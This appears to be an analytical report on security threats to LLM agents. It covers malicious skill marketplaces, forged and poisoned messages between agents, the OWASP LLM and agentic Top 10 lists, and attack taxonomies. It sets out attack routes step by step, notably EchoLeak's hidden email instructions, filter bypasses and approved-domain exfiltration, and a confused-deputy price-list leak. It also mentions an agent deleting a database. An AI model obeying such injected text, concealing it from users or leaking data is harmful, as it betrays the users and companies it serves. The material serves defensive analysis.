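Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious differ by a factor of about 75. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or 12%, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), and later raised its count to 824 as the marketplace grew. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 from public registries, or 0.16%. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned 150,108 skills in seven registries and confirmed 400 as malicious, or 0.27%.

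Koi's figure is for a single marketplace during an active campaign, which probably explains most of the gap. The *MalSkills* figure is probably too low because people checked only the 620 skills that the software had flagged. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub by hand, but counted copies republished under other names as separate skills.

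Deng and colleagues cite a much higher figure, about 26%, but this is the share of skills with security vulnerabilities, including honest mistakes by developers.

These percentages don't measure a particular user's chance of installing a malicious skill. That chance depends on which skills people choose, and the ClawHavoc attackers had manipulated the rankings that guide their choices.

### Forged messages between agents

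Suppose the company splits the email assistant into three agents. A reader opens the mail and passes on what each supplier wants, a researcher finds the relevant files, and a sender writes and sends the replies. Each agent now has fewer tools, so an attacker who takes over one of them can do less. But the sender no longer sees the supplier's message and has to rely on the reader's account of it.

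The agents might exchange messages through a shared queue that accepts whatever sender name a message gives. An intruder on the company's network could then post a request under the reader's name. Older network protocols have the same weakness. The original email protocol, for example, could not check that a message came from the address it gave.

Digital signatures, the conventional defense against forged messages, work well for messages between agents. The sender's software signs each message with a private key, and the recipient's software checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly that message. Each message also needs a serial number or timestamp so that the recipient can detect when an intruder has recorded a genuine message and sent it again.

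### What a signature doesn't prove

Signatures would not stop the following attack:

1. A supplier's email contains hidden text that presents the company's price list as part of the order enquiry.
2. The reader treats the hidden text as part of the enquiry and includes a request for the price list in its message.
3. The reader's software signs the message.
4. The sender's software checks the signature, finds it valid, and emails the price list to the supplier.

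Nobody forged or altered a message between the agents. The reader is a confused deputy that used its valid key to sign a request prompted by a stranger's text. The signature correctly shows that the request came from the reader, but it can't show what prompted it. Signing the supplier's email wouldn't have helped either, since that would only have proved that the supplier sent it.

The sender therefore needs its own limits on what the reader may ask for. Knowing that the request derived from outside mail would also help, but the reader's summary doesn't reliably show that.

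Agents may also be more vulnerable to text from other agents than to text from users. In *MemPoison* (2026), a laboratory test of ten agents, planted content corrupted memory more often when it came from another agent or a tool than when it came from the user. Without defences, the overall corruption rate was between 55% and 67%.

### Comparison with network worms

A network worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next by exploiting a flaw, without anyone's help. Injected text could spread in a similar way if it made each agent include it in messages to others, as in the email attack that Greshake and colleagues described in 2023. Whether it spreads depends on the average number of new agents that each affected agent affects in turn:

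```
R = c * p
```

Here *c* is the number of agents that an affected agent writes to, and *p* is the chance that a recipient obeys the text and passes it on. The attack grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it stays below 1. If each agent writes to ten others, more than one in ten must obey the text and pass it on for the attack to grow. A defence that only makes injection less likely could therefore stop an outbreak, even though it can't guarantee any single agent's safety.

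A worm usually depends on a flaw in particular software, and a patch protects every machine that installs it. Injected text doesn't rely on a single flaw that can be patched, and it can work on more than one model. Yang and colleagues optimised their planted texts against GPT-5.6 Luna and found strong effects on three other models. But a worm copies itself exactly, while an agent may reword what it passes on, so the text stops spreading along a chain of agents if one agent's summary leaves out the request to forward it.

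Guo and colleagues found two skills on ClawHub that contained instructions to spread to other agents, but they don't report any actual spread. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists three "production incidents", including one in which a compromised agent took over a company's whole network of agents. The description includes no company or date, so it is weak evidence that this has happened outside a laboratory. Xu and colleagues describe research on the risks of interaction between agents as largely exploratory.

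### Cascading faults

A fault can also spread from agent to agent without an attacker. Suppose a supplier offers 100 units and the reader agent reports 1,000. The researcher agent then concludes that the company has enough stock for a large order, and the sender agent promises the goods to a customer.

Conventional systems have cascading failures too. When one server fails under heavy load, its traffic moves to the others and may overload them. The failing server usually produces errors or stops responding, so monitoring software can detect the problem and cut the server off. The reader with the wrong number responds on time and in the correct format, so the same monitoring would not detect a problem.

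Repetition can then make the mistake look more reliable. By the time the sender writes to the customer, the wrong number may appear in the reader's message, the researcher's report and a saved note, all because of one misreading. Yang and colleagues suggest that several copies of a planted instruction can similarly make it look like an established rule. The company would have to check the number against the supplier's original message before the sender promises anything, because the other agents would only repeat the wrong number.

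## The OWASP lists of LLM and agent risks

OWASP publishes two Top 10 lists of security risks, one for LLM applications and one for agents. Prompt injection, tool misuse, poisoned memory and cascading faults each appear on at least one of them. Neither list is legally binding, but auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's documents as a baseline, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) by Respan, a company that sells security testing for agents. A threat's place on a list can therefore affect what companies spend money on.

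### The Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026

OWASP published the third edition of its LLM list on 3 August 2026. The last column shows each entry's position in the 2025 edition.

| 2026 rank | Entry | What it covers | 2025 rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Prompt Injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data leaving through an unauthorised channel | 2 |
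| 3 | Excessive Agency | Unnecessary functions, permissions or autonomy that let a bad output do damage | 6 |
| 4 | Supply Chain | Compromised models, data or software from third parties | 3 |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | Corruption of training data, retrieved data or the model itself | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs, disrupts the service or lets someone copy the model | 10 |
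| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong output that is credible enough for a person or program to act on | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | Extraction of instructions, tool descriptions or rules that users should not see | 7, as System Prompt Leakage |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the similarity search that selects text for the model | 8 |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | Other software using the model's output without checking it | 5 |

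**Sensitive information** can leak through the model's answer, but also through channels such as tool-call arguments, logs and response times, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* by HackerDNA, a security training company. HackerDNA also describes a 2023 attack, cited by OWASP and costing about $200, in which prompts made of repeated tokens led OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to output over 10,000 memorised pieces of its training data.

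In **unbounded consumption**, an attacker spends almost nothing to make the victim pay for a lot of computing. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs, a software security firm, that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations. For instance, a stranger's message might make the email assistant run a long series of file searches. Limiting the number of messages would not help much, because a single message can be expensive.

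**Hidden context** might include the largest discount the assistant is allowed to offer, which customers would have a reason to look for. According to SC Media, OWASP advises developers to assume outsiders can discover this text and to keep passwords and access tokens out of it.

An **embedding** is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that software can find passages with similar meanings. Suppose a provider keeps several companies' documents in one index and searches all of it before checking permissions. HackerDNA explains that one customer could learn about another's documents from the number of results or the response time, even if the search never returns those documents.

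**Improper output handling** includes running a model-written database query without checking it, which can allow ordinary SQL injection. The 2026 edition adds the case of programs that automatically load images from addresses in the model's reply. SpAIware used this method to steal ChatGPT conversations.

OWASP added new threats to existing entries because it thought extra categories would fragment the list. Prompt injection, for example, now includes instructions hidden in images and audio. The entries' numbers have also changed, which can confuse readers of old security reports. LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and now means unbounded consumption.

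### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP (2025) says it designed the agent list in response to incidents. Its example of goal hijacking is EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data, and its example of tool misuse is an incident involving Amazon Q, a coding assistant.

The last column below matches the two lists by subject. The matches are approximate, and they are not OWASP's official mapping.

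| Number | Entry | What it covers | Closest LLM entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Malicious content that changes an agent's objective or decisions | Prompt Injection |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Harmful use of a legitimate tool | Excessive Agency |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Reuse, escalation or leaking of credentials and access | Excessive Agency, Sensitive Information Disclosure |
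| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Compromised tools, prompts, plugins or agents | Supply Chain |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | An agent writing or running unsafe code | Improper Output Handling |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted content that affects an agent's later decisions | Data and Model Poisoning, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged or altered messages between agents | None |
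| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | A fault that spreads through connected agents | Misinformation, in part |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approving something harmful because they trust the agent | Misinformation, in part |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | Agents that depart from their purpose while acting | None |

Some sources use other names for these entries. For example, OWASP's December 2025 press release uses "Agent Behavior Hijacking" for Agent Goal Hijack.

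Eight of the ten agent entries at least partly repeat something on the LLM list, but they are often more specific. For example, excessive agency on the LLM list covers both an agent with a delete function it doesn't need and an agent with somebody else's access token. The agent list puts the second case under identity and privilege abuse.

Unbounded consumption and hidden context exposure have no entries of their own on the agent list, though both can affect agents. The security firm Invicti reports in its *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that the entries on excessive agency and unbounded consumption now refer readers to the agent list. Some threats therefore apply to both sides of OWASP's distinction between a model as a component and a model as an actor.

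A single incident can also fall under several entries. According to Claw Times, OWASP's review of early 2026 covers eight incidents and maps each to both lists. In one, attackers used Anthropic's Claude and other AI tools to break into Mexican government agencies, exposing about 150 GB of tax and voter data. OWASP's labels for it include excessive agency, sensitive information disclosure and tool misuse. These labels fit the breach only loosely, because the attackers used the model as their own tool against ordinary government systems.

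### Least agency

The agent list introduced the principle of least agency. Aikido, a security vendor, summarises it as giving agents only the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* applies the principle to permissions as well as autonomy.

Least privilege, the older principle, limits which resources a component can use. Least agency also limits what it may decide alone. If the email assistant can only read the inbox, search the order files and send mail, and needs all three abilities, it satisfies least privilege. But it has less agency if it drafts replies for an employee to send than if it answers every supplier unsupervised. If the job is only to report whether an order has shipped, a fixed program could look up the order number, and the company might not need an agent.

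Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the emphasis on restricting agents. He told ReversingLabs that systems can repair their own security flaws only if they have enough agency, and that the cure for excessive agency is "more agency" with the right aim. This is a reason to give a repair agent access to the code it repairs, but a weak reason to let an email assistant delete files. Least agency would already allow the repair agent whatever its job requires. A harder problem is that an agent's job may be so broad that limiting it to "the minimum it needs" rules out very little.

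### How OWASP ranked the LLM risks

OWASP ranked earlier editions of the LLM list by practitioners' votes alone. For 2026 it also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to sort them, and that 6,639 (86%) had enough detail. The final score was a weighted average:

```
score = 0.75 * vote + 0.25 * incidents
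```

The project's leaders gave the vote more weight than the data because one noisy year of data could otherwise override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They considered a quarter of the weight enough for the data to move an entry when the two differed widely.

The two numbers in the formula probably aren't plain ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, so its average rank would be at least:

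```
0.75 * 1 + 0.25 * 11 = 3.5
```

Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If it came second in both, its average rank of 2 would have put it first. OWASP may instead have used something like each entry's share of the votes, so that a large lead among voters could make up for few incidents.

The incident data also combine records from vulnerability databases, which describe flaws that somebody found, possibly before any attacker did, with records from databases of AI harms, which describe damage. Their total doesn't measure how often attackers strike or how much harm they do, and a plain count gives a leaked test file the same weight as a stolen customer database.

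### Which risks moved

In Invicti's table, unbounded consumption rose four places, from tenth to sixth, and excessive agency rose three, from sixth to third, though Invicti calls excessive agency's rise the biggest on the list. Misinformation rose two places, and improper output handling fell five.

The other six entries kept their order relative to one another, so any change in their rank comes from those four moves. Supply chain risk, for instance, dropped from third to fourth only because excessive agency passed it, so the drop isn't evidence that voters or OWASP consider it less dangerous.

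The same caution applies to the drop in improper output handling's rank. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP tool for checking software containers, told ReversingLabs that an entry can drop because the risks above it became more urgent. HackerDNA suggests that output handling fell because web developers already know how to fix it. Either could be true, but OWASP also changed its method between the two editions, so we can't tell from the ranks alone how much of any move reflects a change in the risk.

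Excessive agency has the best support for its new position. In OWASP's September announcement, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent security firm Zenity, says that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* attributes the rise of unbounded consumption to the practitioners' vote.

### Why so few recorded incidents involve prompt injection

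OWASP attributes the gap between prompt injection's rank and its incident count to what it calls a defense effect. Infosecurity Magazine quotes it as saying that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further and says that low counts mean the defences are working.

The count alone can't establish this. The number of attacks that appear in the data as prompt injection depends on four quantities:

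```
recorded = A * s * r * c
```

Here *A* is the number of attempted attacks, *s* is the share that succeed, *r* is the share of successes that reach a public database, and *c* is the share of those records that the classifier labels as prompt injection. OWASP's explanation is that *s* is low. A low value for any of the others would have the same effect, as these invented numbers show:

| Explanation | Attempts | Succeed | Reach a database | Labelled as injection | Recorded |
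| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong defences | 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 100% | 50 |
| Under-reporting | 10,000 | 50% | 1% | 100% | 50 |
| Classification by outcome | 10,000 | 5% | 50% | 20% | 50 |
| Few real attacks | 200 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50 |

**Strong defences.** Companies work hard to prevent prompt injection, and the newest models resist it better than older ones. But the idea that defences are strong fits poorly with other statements by OWASP and its members. HackerDNA reports that OWASP's own advice on prompt injection opens by admitting that there is no reliable way to prevent it. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, more attacks should be succeeding.

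OWASP could answer that good system design prevents harm even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. For example, if an assistant can only save drafts, an injected message does little damage, so nobody would report it. But the record also contains many cases of excessive agency, which suggests that plenty of companies haven't limited their agents this way. OWASP's explanation also refers to "mature teams", but companies with weaker security use language models too, and successful attacks on them should still produce incidents.

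LLM security problems can be under-reported. Victims may not trace a leak to the email that caused it, and some flaws don't fit in the vulnerability databases. A CVE record has to name a vendor and an affected code base, which is awkward for an assistant that a company built for its own staff. Vendors may also decide that a finding isn't a security flaw, as OpenAI first did with the false memories in ChatGPT.

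**Classification by outcome.** Prompt injection is a way of causing harm and sensitive information disclosure is a kind of harm, so a single incident can involve both, as the theft of the company's price list does. If OWASP's classifiers gave each incident only one label, the theft could easily be counted as disclosure and not as injection.

For example, the title of the CVE record for Claude Code's ping flaw attributes the flaw to the permissive allowlist and doesn't mention the hidden instruction that started the attack. A classifier that relied on the title would probably choose excessive agency or sensitive information disclosure.

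There have been few real prompt injection attacks, possibly because criminals have had little reason to bother with them. The ClawHavoc attackers, for example, relied on ordinary malware. This would be the least comforting explanation for defenders, because attacks could increase quickly once agents control more money and data.

### What data would decide between them

The easiest test is to reclassify the 6,639 incidents, allowing several labels for each and recording separately how the attack began and what damage followed. If the count for prompt injection rose sharply, the original classification would explain much of the gap. Researchers could do this without finding new incidents, although vaguely described ones would remain hard to label.

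Attempts are harder to count, but researchers could set up decoy email assistants with public addresses and fake company files, some with defences and some without. If few malicious messages reached either group, that would suggest attacks are rare. If many arrived and succeeded only against the unprotected assistants, that would be good evidence for OWASP's explanation. Decoys would miss attackers who choose their victims carefully, so companies would also need to share their logs of blocked and successful attempts.

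Investigators could measure under-reporting by examining a random sample of companies that use agents and comparing the incidents they find with those in public databases. They could also examine known data leaks whose cause nobody has identified. Both approaches would depend on whether the companies had kept the model's inputs and tool calls.

Until someone collects such data, classification by outcome and under-reporting seem at least as likely as the defense effect. Classification probably has at least some influence, since prompt injection can easily lead to other risks on the list.

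Prompt injection may still deserve first place because it can lead to many of the other risks. Wilson says the project's members once thought they could largely avoid it with enough care, as with SQL injection, but now consider it unavoidable. This supports the ranking better than an incident count, which could be low for four different reasons.

### Whether misinformation belongs on a security list

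Practitioners voted misinformation near the bottom, although it ranked near the top in the incident record. According to Respan, this was the widest disagreement on the list. Misinformation ranked only seventh because the vote carried more weight.

The gap may partly come from the choice of data. A database of AI harms is likely to contain many cases in which a model was simply wrong, because it exists to collect such cases. These errors are also easier to identify than prompt injection, since anyone can check a false answer against the facts, while tracing a leak to a hidden instruction takes an investigation.

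Mend.io concludes from the record that the most expensive failures had no attacker. This conclusion goes beyond the published result, which covers how often incidents occurred but not what they cost.

Including misinformation is open to an obvious objection, since it often involves no attacker, as when the email assistant tells an employee the wrong delivery date. The remedies also differ from most security work. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP recommends basing answers on authoritative, current sources and checking claims before acting on them. This would be good advice for any software that answers questions, and a security team may be the wrong group to test whether the answers are accurate.

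OWASP includes it because model output now leads to tool calls, code and decisions by other agents, so a wrong answer can become a wrong action. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant reports a critical flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. An agent with permission to change the live system might instead try to fix the nonexistent flaw and break something. NIST's January request also treated such damage as a security matter, even without an attacker.

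Attackers can also exploit model mistakes that they didn't cause. Coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. HackerDNA describes how attackers predict which names the assistants will invent and publish malicious packages under those names. A programmer who follows the assistant's advice then installs the attacker's code. OWASP classifies this attack, known as slopsquatting, as a supply chain risk, but it only works because the model gave false information.

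OWASP's definition includes wrong output that merely influences a person's decision. The entry would be easier to defend if it covered only wrong output that leads to an unauthorised or damaging action, or that an attacker can exploit. A mistaken delivery date in a summary would then be a quality problem, and would belong on the list only if it led to something like the assistant cancelling an order. The 2023 edition called the entry Overreliance, which emphasised people and programs that trust the model too much. That name suits a security list better, because developers can control what their software does with an answer even when they can't make every answer correct.

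Mixing accidents with attacks also makes the ranking harder to interpret. If a model and its tasks stay much the same, last year's errors are a reasonable guide to next year's. But attackers change their methods when a company adds a check, so a low count of past injections is a poor guide to what they will try next. Incident data therefore deserve more weight for misinformation than for prompt injection, but OWASP gave them a weight of 25% for both.

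## Other ways of classifying the threats, with one attack classified by each

OWASP's lists mostly name things that can go wrong, such as a leak or a poisoned memory. Other classifications sort threats by what attackers do or want, by which part of a system fails, or by the mistake a developer made. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is useful for comparing these classifications because it passed through several parts of the product and its steps are public.

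### How EchoLeak worked

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using emails and files they have permission to read. Researchers at the firm Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May and published the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. The attacker had no access to the victim's Copilot and only needed to send an employee an email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe an attack with this structure:

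1. The attacker sends an email that contains instructions for Copilot but reads like an ordinary request to the recipient. Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts doesn't recognise it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something internal. Copilot retrieves the attacker's email along with company material and puts both in the context window.
3. The model follows the email's instructions and writes sensitive details into a web address in its answer. Copilot's filter removes links in the usual notation but misses a variant that lists the address separately.
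4. The answer presents the address as the source of an image, so the employee's software tries to load it automatically.
5. That software loads images only from approved domains. The attacker therefore routes the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which contacts the attacker's server and passes on the data.

The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image. Reddy and Gujral call the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to click on anything in the answer. The attack still works only if the employee uses Copilot and Copilot retrieves the email.

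Aim Security coined the category "LLM Scope Violation" for the flaw. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) defines it as manipulating a model into leaking information beyond its intended context.

Reddy and Gujral seem to overstate the case when they call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a production AI system. The SpAIware researcher had already demonstrated an attack that stole conversations from ChatGPT's Mac app in 2024, although it began with a user opening a malicious document or website. Microsoft also said there was no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against a customer.

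### Sorting by what attackers do and what they want

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders operate in company networks. Both describe attacks in terms of tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage, such as getting into a system or stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS also includes case studies, which describe documented attacks as sequences of tactics and techniques.

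CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* gives the current release as 2026.05, dated 27 May 2026. That release has 16 tactics, about 101 techniques (170 with sub-techniques) and 57 case studies. EC-Council, which trains security staff, also counts 35 mitigations. The catalogue is growing fast. In autumn 2025, version 5.0.0 had 112 techniques and sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025).

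That version also began grading the evidence for each technique:

- **Feasible:** it has worked in research.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a test on a realistic system.
- **Realized:** a real attacker has used it in an incident.

The grades help because not all the case studies describe crimes. One of CyberDefenders' examples is an exercise in which Microsoft's own testers copied an internal model, although CyberDefenders calls the case studies real attacks. EchoLeak alone would support only the middle grade for the techniques it used.

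ATLAS mainly serves people who detect or rehearse attacks. MITRE (2026) used it to map incidents involving the agent OpenClaw and look for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on, since blocking one could stop several attacks. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) describes code for rehearsing attacks, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots.

Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK. CyberDefenders considers the other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, the most important for defending AI. Those two cover little of EchoLeak because the attacker had no access to the victim's Copilot, although preparing the email could count as staging. Most of the attack falls under ATT&CK tactics such as Initial Access, Defense Evasion and Exfiltration, and its AI-specific part appears in the techniques listed under them.

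The March 2025 edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, usually called AI 100-2, classifies attacks by whether they happen during training or after deployment, what the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows and controls. For generative AI, the attacker may want to disrupt the service, corrupt its output, obtain private information or get the model to produce forbidden content. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the model's internal details, to black-box, where the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. The taxonomy gives researchers and standards writers a common vocabulary.

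EchoLeak is an indirect prompt injection against a deployed model, and its goal is to obtain private information. The attacker's knowledge is harder to classify. The attack needed no information about the model's internals, which suggests black-box, but the attacker had to know about the software around the model, specifically how Copilot's link filter worked and which domains it approved.

### Sorting by what fails

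Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems, first published in April 2025, classifies each failure as a matter of security or safety, and as either new with agents or already present in other AI systems. For example, one agent impersonating another is a new security failure, and hallucination is an existing safety failure. The taxonomy is mainly for people who design and review agents, and including safety lets them consider accidents and attacks together.

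Under this scheme, EchoLeak is an existing security failure called cross-domain prompt injection. Microsoft had used nearly the same name for the classifier that EchoLeak bypassed. "Existing" means only that the problem is older than agents, but a design team may take it to mean that the problem is under control.

MAESTRO is a threat-modelling method published in February 2025 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. It divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. An architect lists the threats to each layer and then looks for attacks that cross layers.

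EchoLeak illustrates the second step. The model followed a stranger's instructions, the retrieval system mixed the stranger's text with company data, and an approved web service carried the data out. Separate teams might run these three parts, and each could reasonably expect another to stop the attack. MAESTRO helps them see the whole route, but it doesn't give the attack a single label for counting incidents.

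MITRE's CWE catalogue describes mistakes in software, regardless of who exploits them. CWE-1427 covers programs that build prompts from outside data in a way that stops the model from distinguishing that data from the developer's instructions. CWE-1426 covers programs that don't properly validate a generative model's output. Developers use these entries to prevent flaws, and people who write CVE records use them to label flaws.

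Both entries apply to EchoLeak, the first to the retrieved email and the second to the link that the filter missed. The Teams service adds server-side request forgery (CWE-918), an older weakness familiar to web security testers, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request on their behalf. The CWE-1426 entry includes a caution about using it for prompt injection, which can exploit many different weaknesses.

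### How three academic surveys sort the literature

Chu argues that sorting threats by type does not tell a designer where to put a defence. His own scheme has seven layers: the foundation model, its reasoning, memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, the ecosystem of installed packages and tool servers, and governance, which includes logging and accountability. He combines these with four time scales:

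- **Instantaneous:** the attacker's text does harm within the same call to the model.
- **Session-persistent:** it does harm later in the same session.
- **Cross-session:** the agent saves it to memory, and it does harm in a later session, as in SpAIware.
- **Not bounded by sessions:** a hidden trigger is in the model's weights or training data, or the agent's behaviour drifts without any single cause.

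He illustrates his argument with three attacks that he classifies under OWASP's "prompt injection". They fall into three of his layers and need different defences. But one poisons a document store, and OWASP's entry on data poisoning also covers corrupted retrieved data, so OWASP might have separated that attack from the other two.

*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2025) classifies threats by four layers of an agent. The perception layer takes in text and other input, the "brain" layer reasons and plans, the action layer runs tools and code, and the interaction layer communicates with other agents, memory stores and outside services.

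Xu and colleagues sort threats by source. Endogenous threats come from the agent's own flaws, exogenous ones from an outside attacker, and interaction threats from the agent's exchanges with tools, people and other agents. They also assign each of 17 threat families a primary mechanism from a list of six. They assign indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking the same mechanism, a failure to separate instructions from data.

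Chu and Hossain and colleagues also counted papers:

| | Chu | Hossain and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | January 2021 to April 2026 | January 2023 to December 2025 |
| Databases searched | 4 | 6 |
| Records found | 1,634 | 743 |
| Papers kept | 116 | 85 |
| Who assigned the categories | One author | Mainly one reviewer; a second checked 15 papers |

Chu removed duplicates and then screened titles, abstracts and full texts. He generally included preprints from before 2025 only if they had at least 20 citations. He placed each paper in one or more of the 28 combinations of layer and time scale, for 144 assignments in total. Only nine of these (6.3%) were in the zone that combines the top three layers with the two slowest time scales. He says this zone holds the most severe threats, and concludes that they receive the least research.

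The low number doesn't show that researchers avoid this combination in particular. The top three layers have 38 assignments and the two slowest time scales have 39. If layer and time scale were unrelated, the expected number in the zone would be:

```
144 * (38 / 144) * (39 / 144) = 10.3
```

Nine is close to that. Researchers write less about the upper layers and about slow attacks, and these two gaps are enough to explain the small zone.

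When a paper was ambiguous, Chu chose the lower layer and the faster time scale, which moved papers out of the zone. But he also admitted 26 recent papers without the usual citations because they covered neglected areas, which could have added papers to the zone. The share stayed below 9% when he tested several changes to the data. The claim about severity is weaker because he did not measure how much harm the attacks could do. His search also excluded most vendor advisories and conference talks, where practitioners often first publish attacks such as EchoLeak.

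Hossain and colleagues found 56 papers (66%) on the perception layer, 35 (41%) on the brain, 24 (28%) on interaction and 4 (4.7%) on action. The percentages add up to more than 100% because a paper could count for several layers. Hossain and colleagues suggest that perception has the most papers because researchers need only access to a model to test a prompt, but need a working agent to test a sandbox escape.

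The 4.7% is doubtful. The paper's table of vulnerabilities cites nine different studies under the action layer, and if all nine are among the 85 papers, the share would be about 11%.

Chu's tool execution layer has 27 of the 144 assignments (19%), more than any other layer except the foundation model. This differs sharply from Hossain and colleagues' count, largely because the two surveys define their layers differently. If malicious text reaches an agent through a tool's result, Chu assigns the attack to tool execution, while Hossain and colleagues assign it to perception. The two surveys therefore don't support a general claim that researchers neglect tools. There is better support for the narrower claim that they neglect sandbox escape, since Hossain and colleagues found only two papers on it and no dedicated method for detecting it.

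They also report 47 attack papers and 12 defence papers, or 3.9 to 1. Elsewhere they count 17 defence studies by adding five on mitigation alone, which lowers the ratio to 2.8 to 1. Chu's set has 64 attack papers and 18 defence papers, or 3.6 to 1. Attack papers outnumber defence papers in both sets, but the ratio depends on what counts as a defence.

### EchoLeak in every scheme

The first row of the table uses Reddy and Gujral's classification, but with the names from OWASP's 2025 edition instead of the 2023 ones.

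The second row follows OWASP, which uses EchoLeak as its example of goal hijacking. The other placements come from applying each scheme's definitions to the five steps.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Where EchoLeak goes | What that leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OWASP LLM list | Risk | Prompt Injection, Excessive Agency, Improper Output Handling, Sensitive Information Disclosure, Misinformation | The order of the steps |
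| OWASP agent list | Risk | Agent Goal Hijack | How the data got out |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacker's tactics and techniques | Initial Access, Execution, Defense Evasion, Collection, Exfiltration | The developer's mistakes |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Stage, goal, knowledge and control | Deployed model, indirect prompt injection, private information | The link filter and approved domains |
| Microsoft's taxonomy | Security or safety, new or existing | Existing security failure: cross-domain prompt injection | The order of the steps |
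| MAESTRO | Architectural layer | Foundation models, data operations, deployment and infrastructure | A single label for counting |
| CWE | Weakness in the software | CWE-1427, CWE-1426, CWE-918 | The attacker's goal |
| Chu | Layer and time scale | Memory or tool execution, instantaneous | How the data got out |
| Hossain and colleagues | Layer | Perception: indirect prompt injection | How the data got out |
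| Xu and colleagues | Source and mechanism | Exogenous: indirect prompt injection | How the data got out |

The schemes are most consistent in how they classify the start of the attack. Four have a category for indirect prompt injection under that name or a similar one, and most of the others have an entry that covers it. They are much less consistent on how the data left. Several have a category for the email but none for the image or the Teams service.

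A company that files EchoLeak only under prompt injection may put all its repair effort into a better classifier, which an attacker can probably evade with different wording. Another repair is to stop Copilot's answers from loading outside images, in which case the attacker would have needed the employee to click a link. ATLAS, CWE and the OWASP LLM list make this repair easier to notice because they have separate entries for the later steps of the attack.

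The OWASP LLM list splits the event into the most parts, and some of the labels are debatable. Reddy and Gujral classify Copilot's retrieval of the email as excessive agency, but Copilot was meant to read the employee's mail. They classify the instruction not to mention the email as overreliance, the 2023 name for the misinformation category, although the theft did not require the employee to believe anything false.

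They also match the steps to NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US government systems. This mapping is more compact because the same two controls, on information flow and boundary protection, apply to the link, the image and the Teams service, so steps that look like separate risks can share a remedy.

It is also unclear which OWASP list should apply to EchoLeak. OWASP uses it to illustrate an agent risk, but Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot couldn't send email on its own. The data leaked because the employee's software loaded an image. NIST's January request would probably have excluded such a system because it didn't act autonomously.

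ATLAS and AI 100-2 describe attackers, so they have no natural place for an accident such as Replit's agent deleting a database. Microsoft's taxonomy and OWASP's agent list can include it.

### Exclusive categories, full coverage and repeatable assignment

A good taxonomy has categories that don't overlap, a place for every relevant threat, and rules clear enough that different people classify the same threat the same way.

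ATLAS doesn't try to sort whole attacks into mutually exclusive categories, because it describes each one as a sequence. Microsoft's four broad groups come closer, but a case of excessive agency may also involve incorrect permissions, which is a separate entry in the same group. Hossain and colleagues call their layers mutually exclusive in function, but they put memory poisoning in the brain layer in their tables and in the interaction layer in their text.

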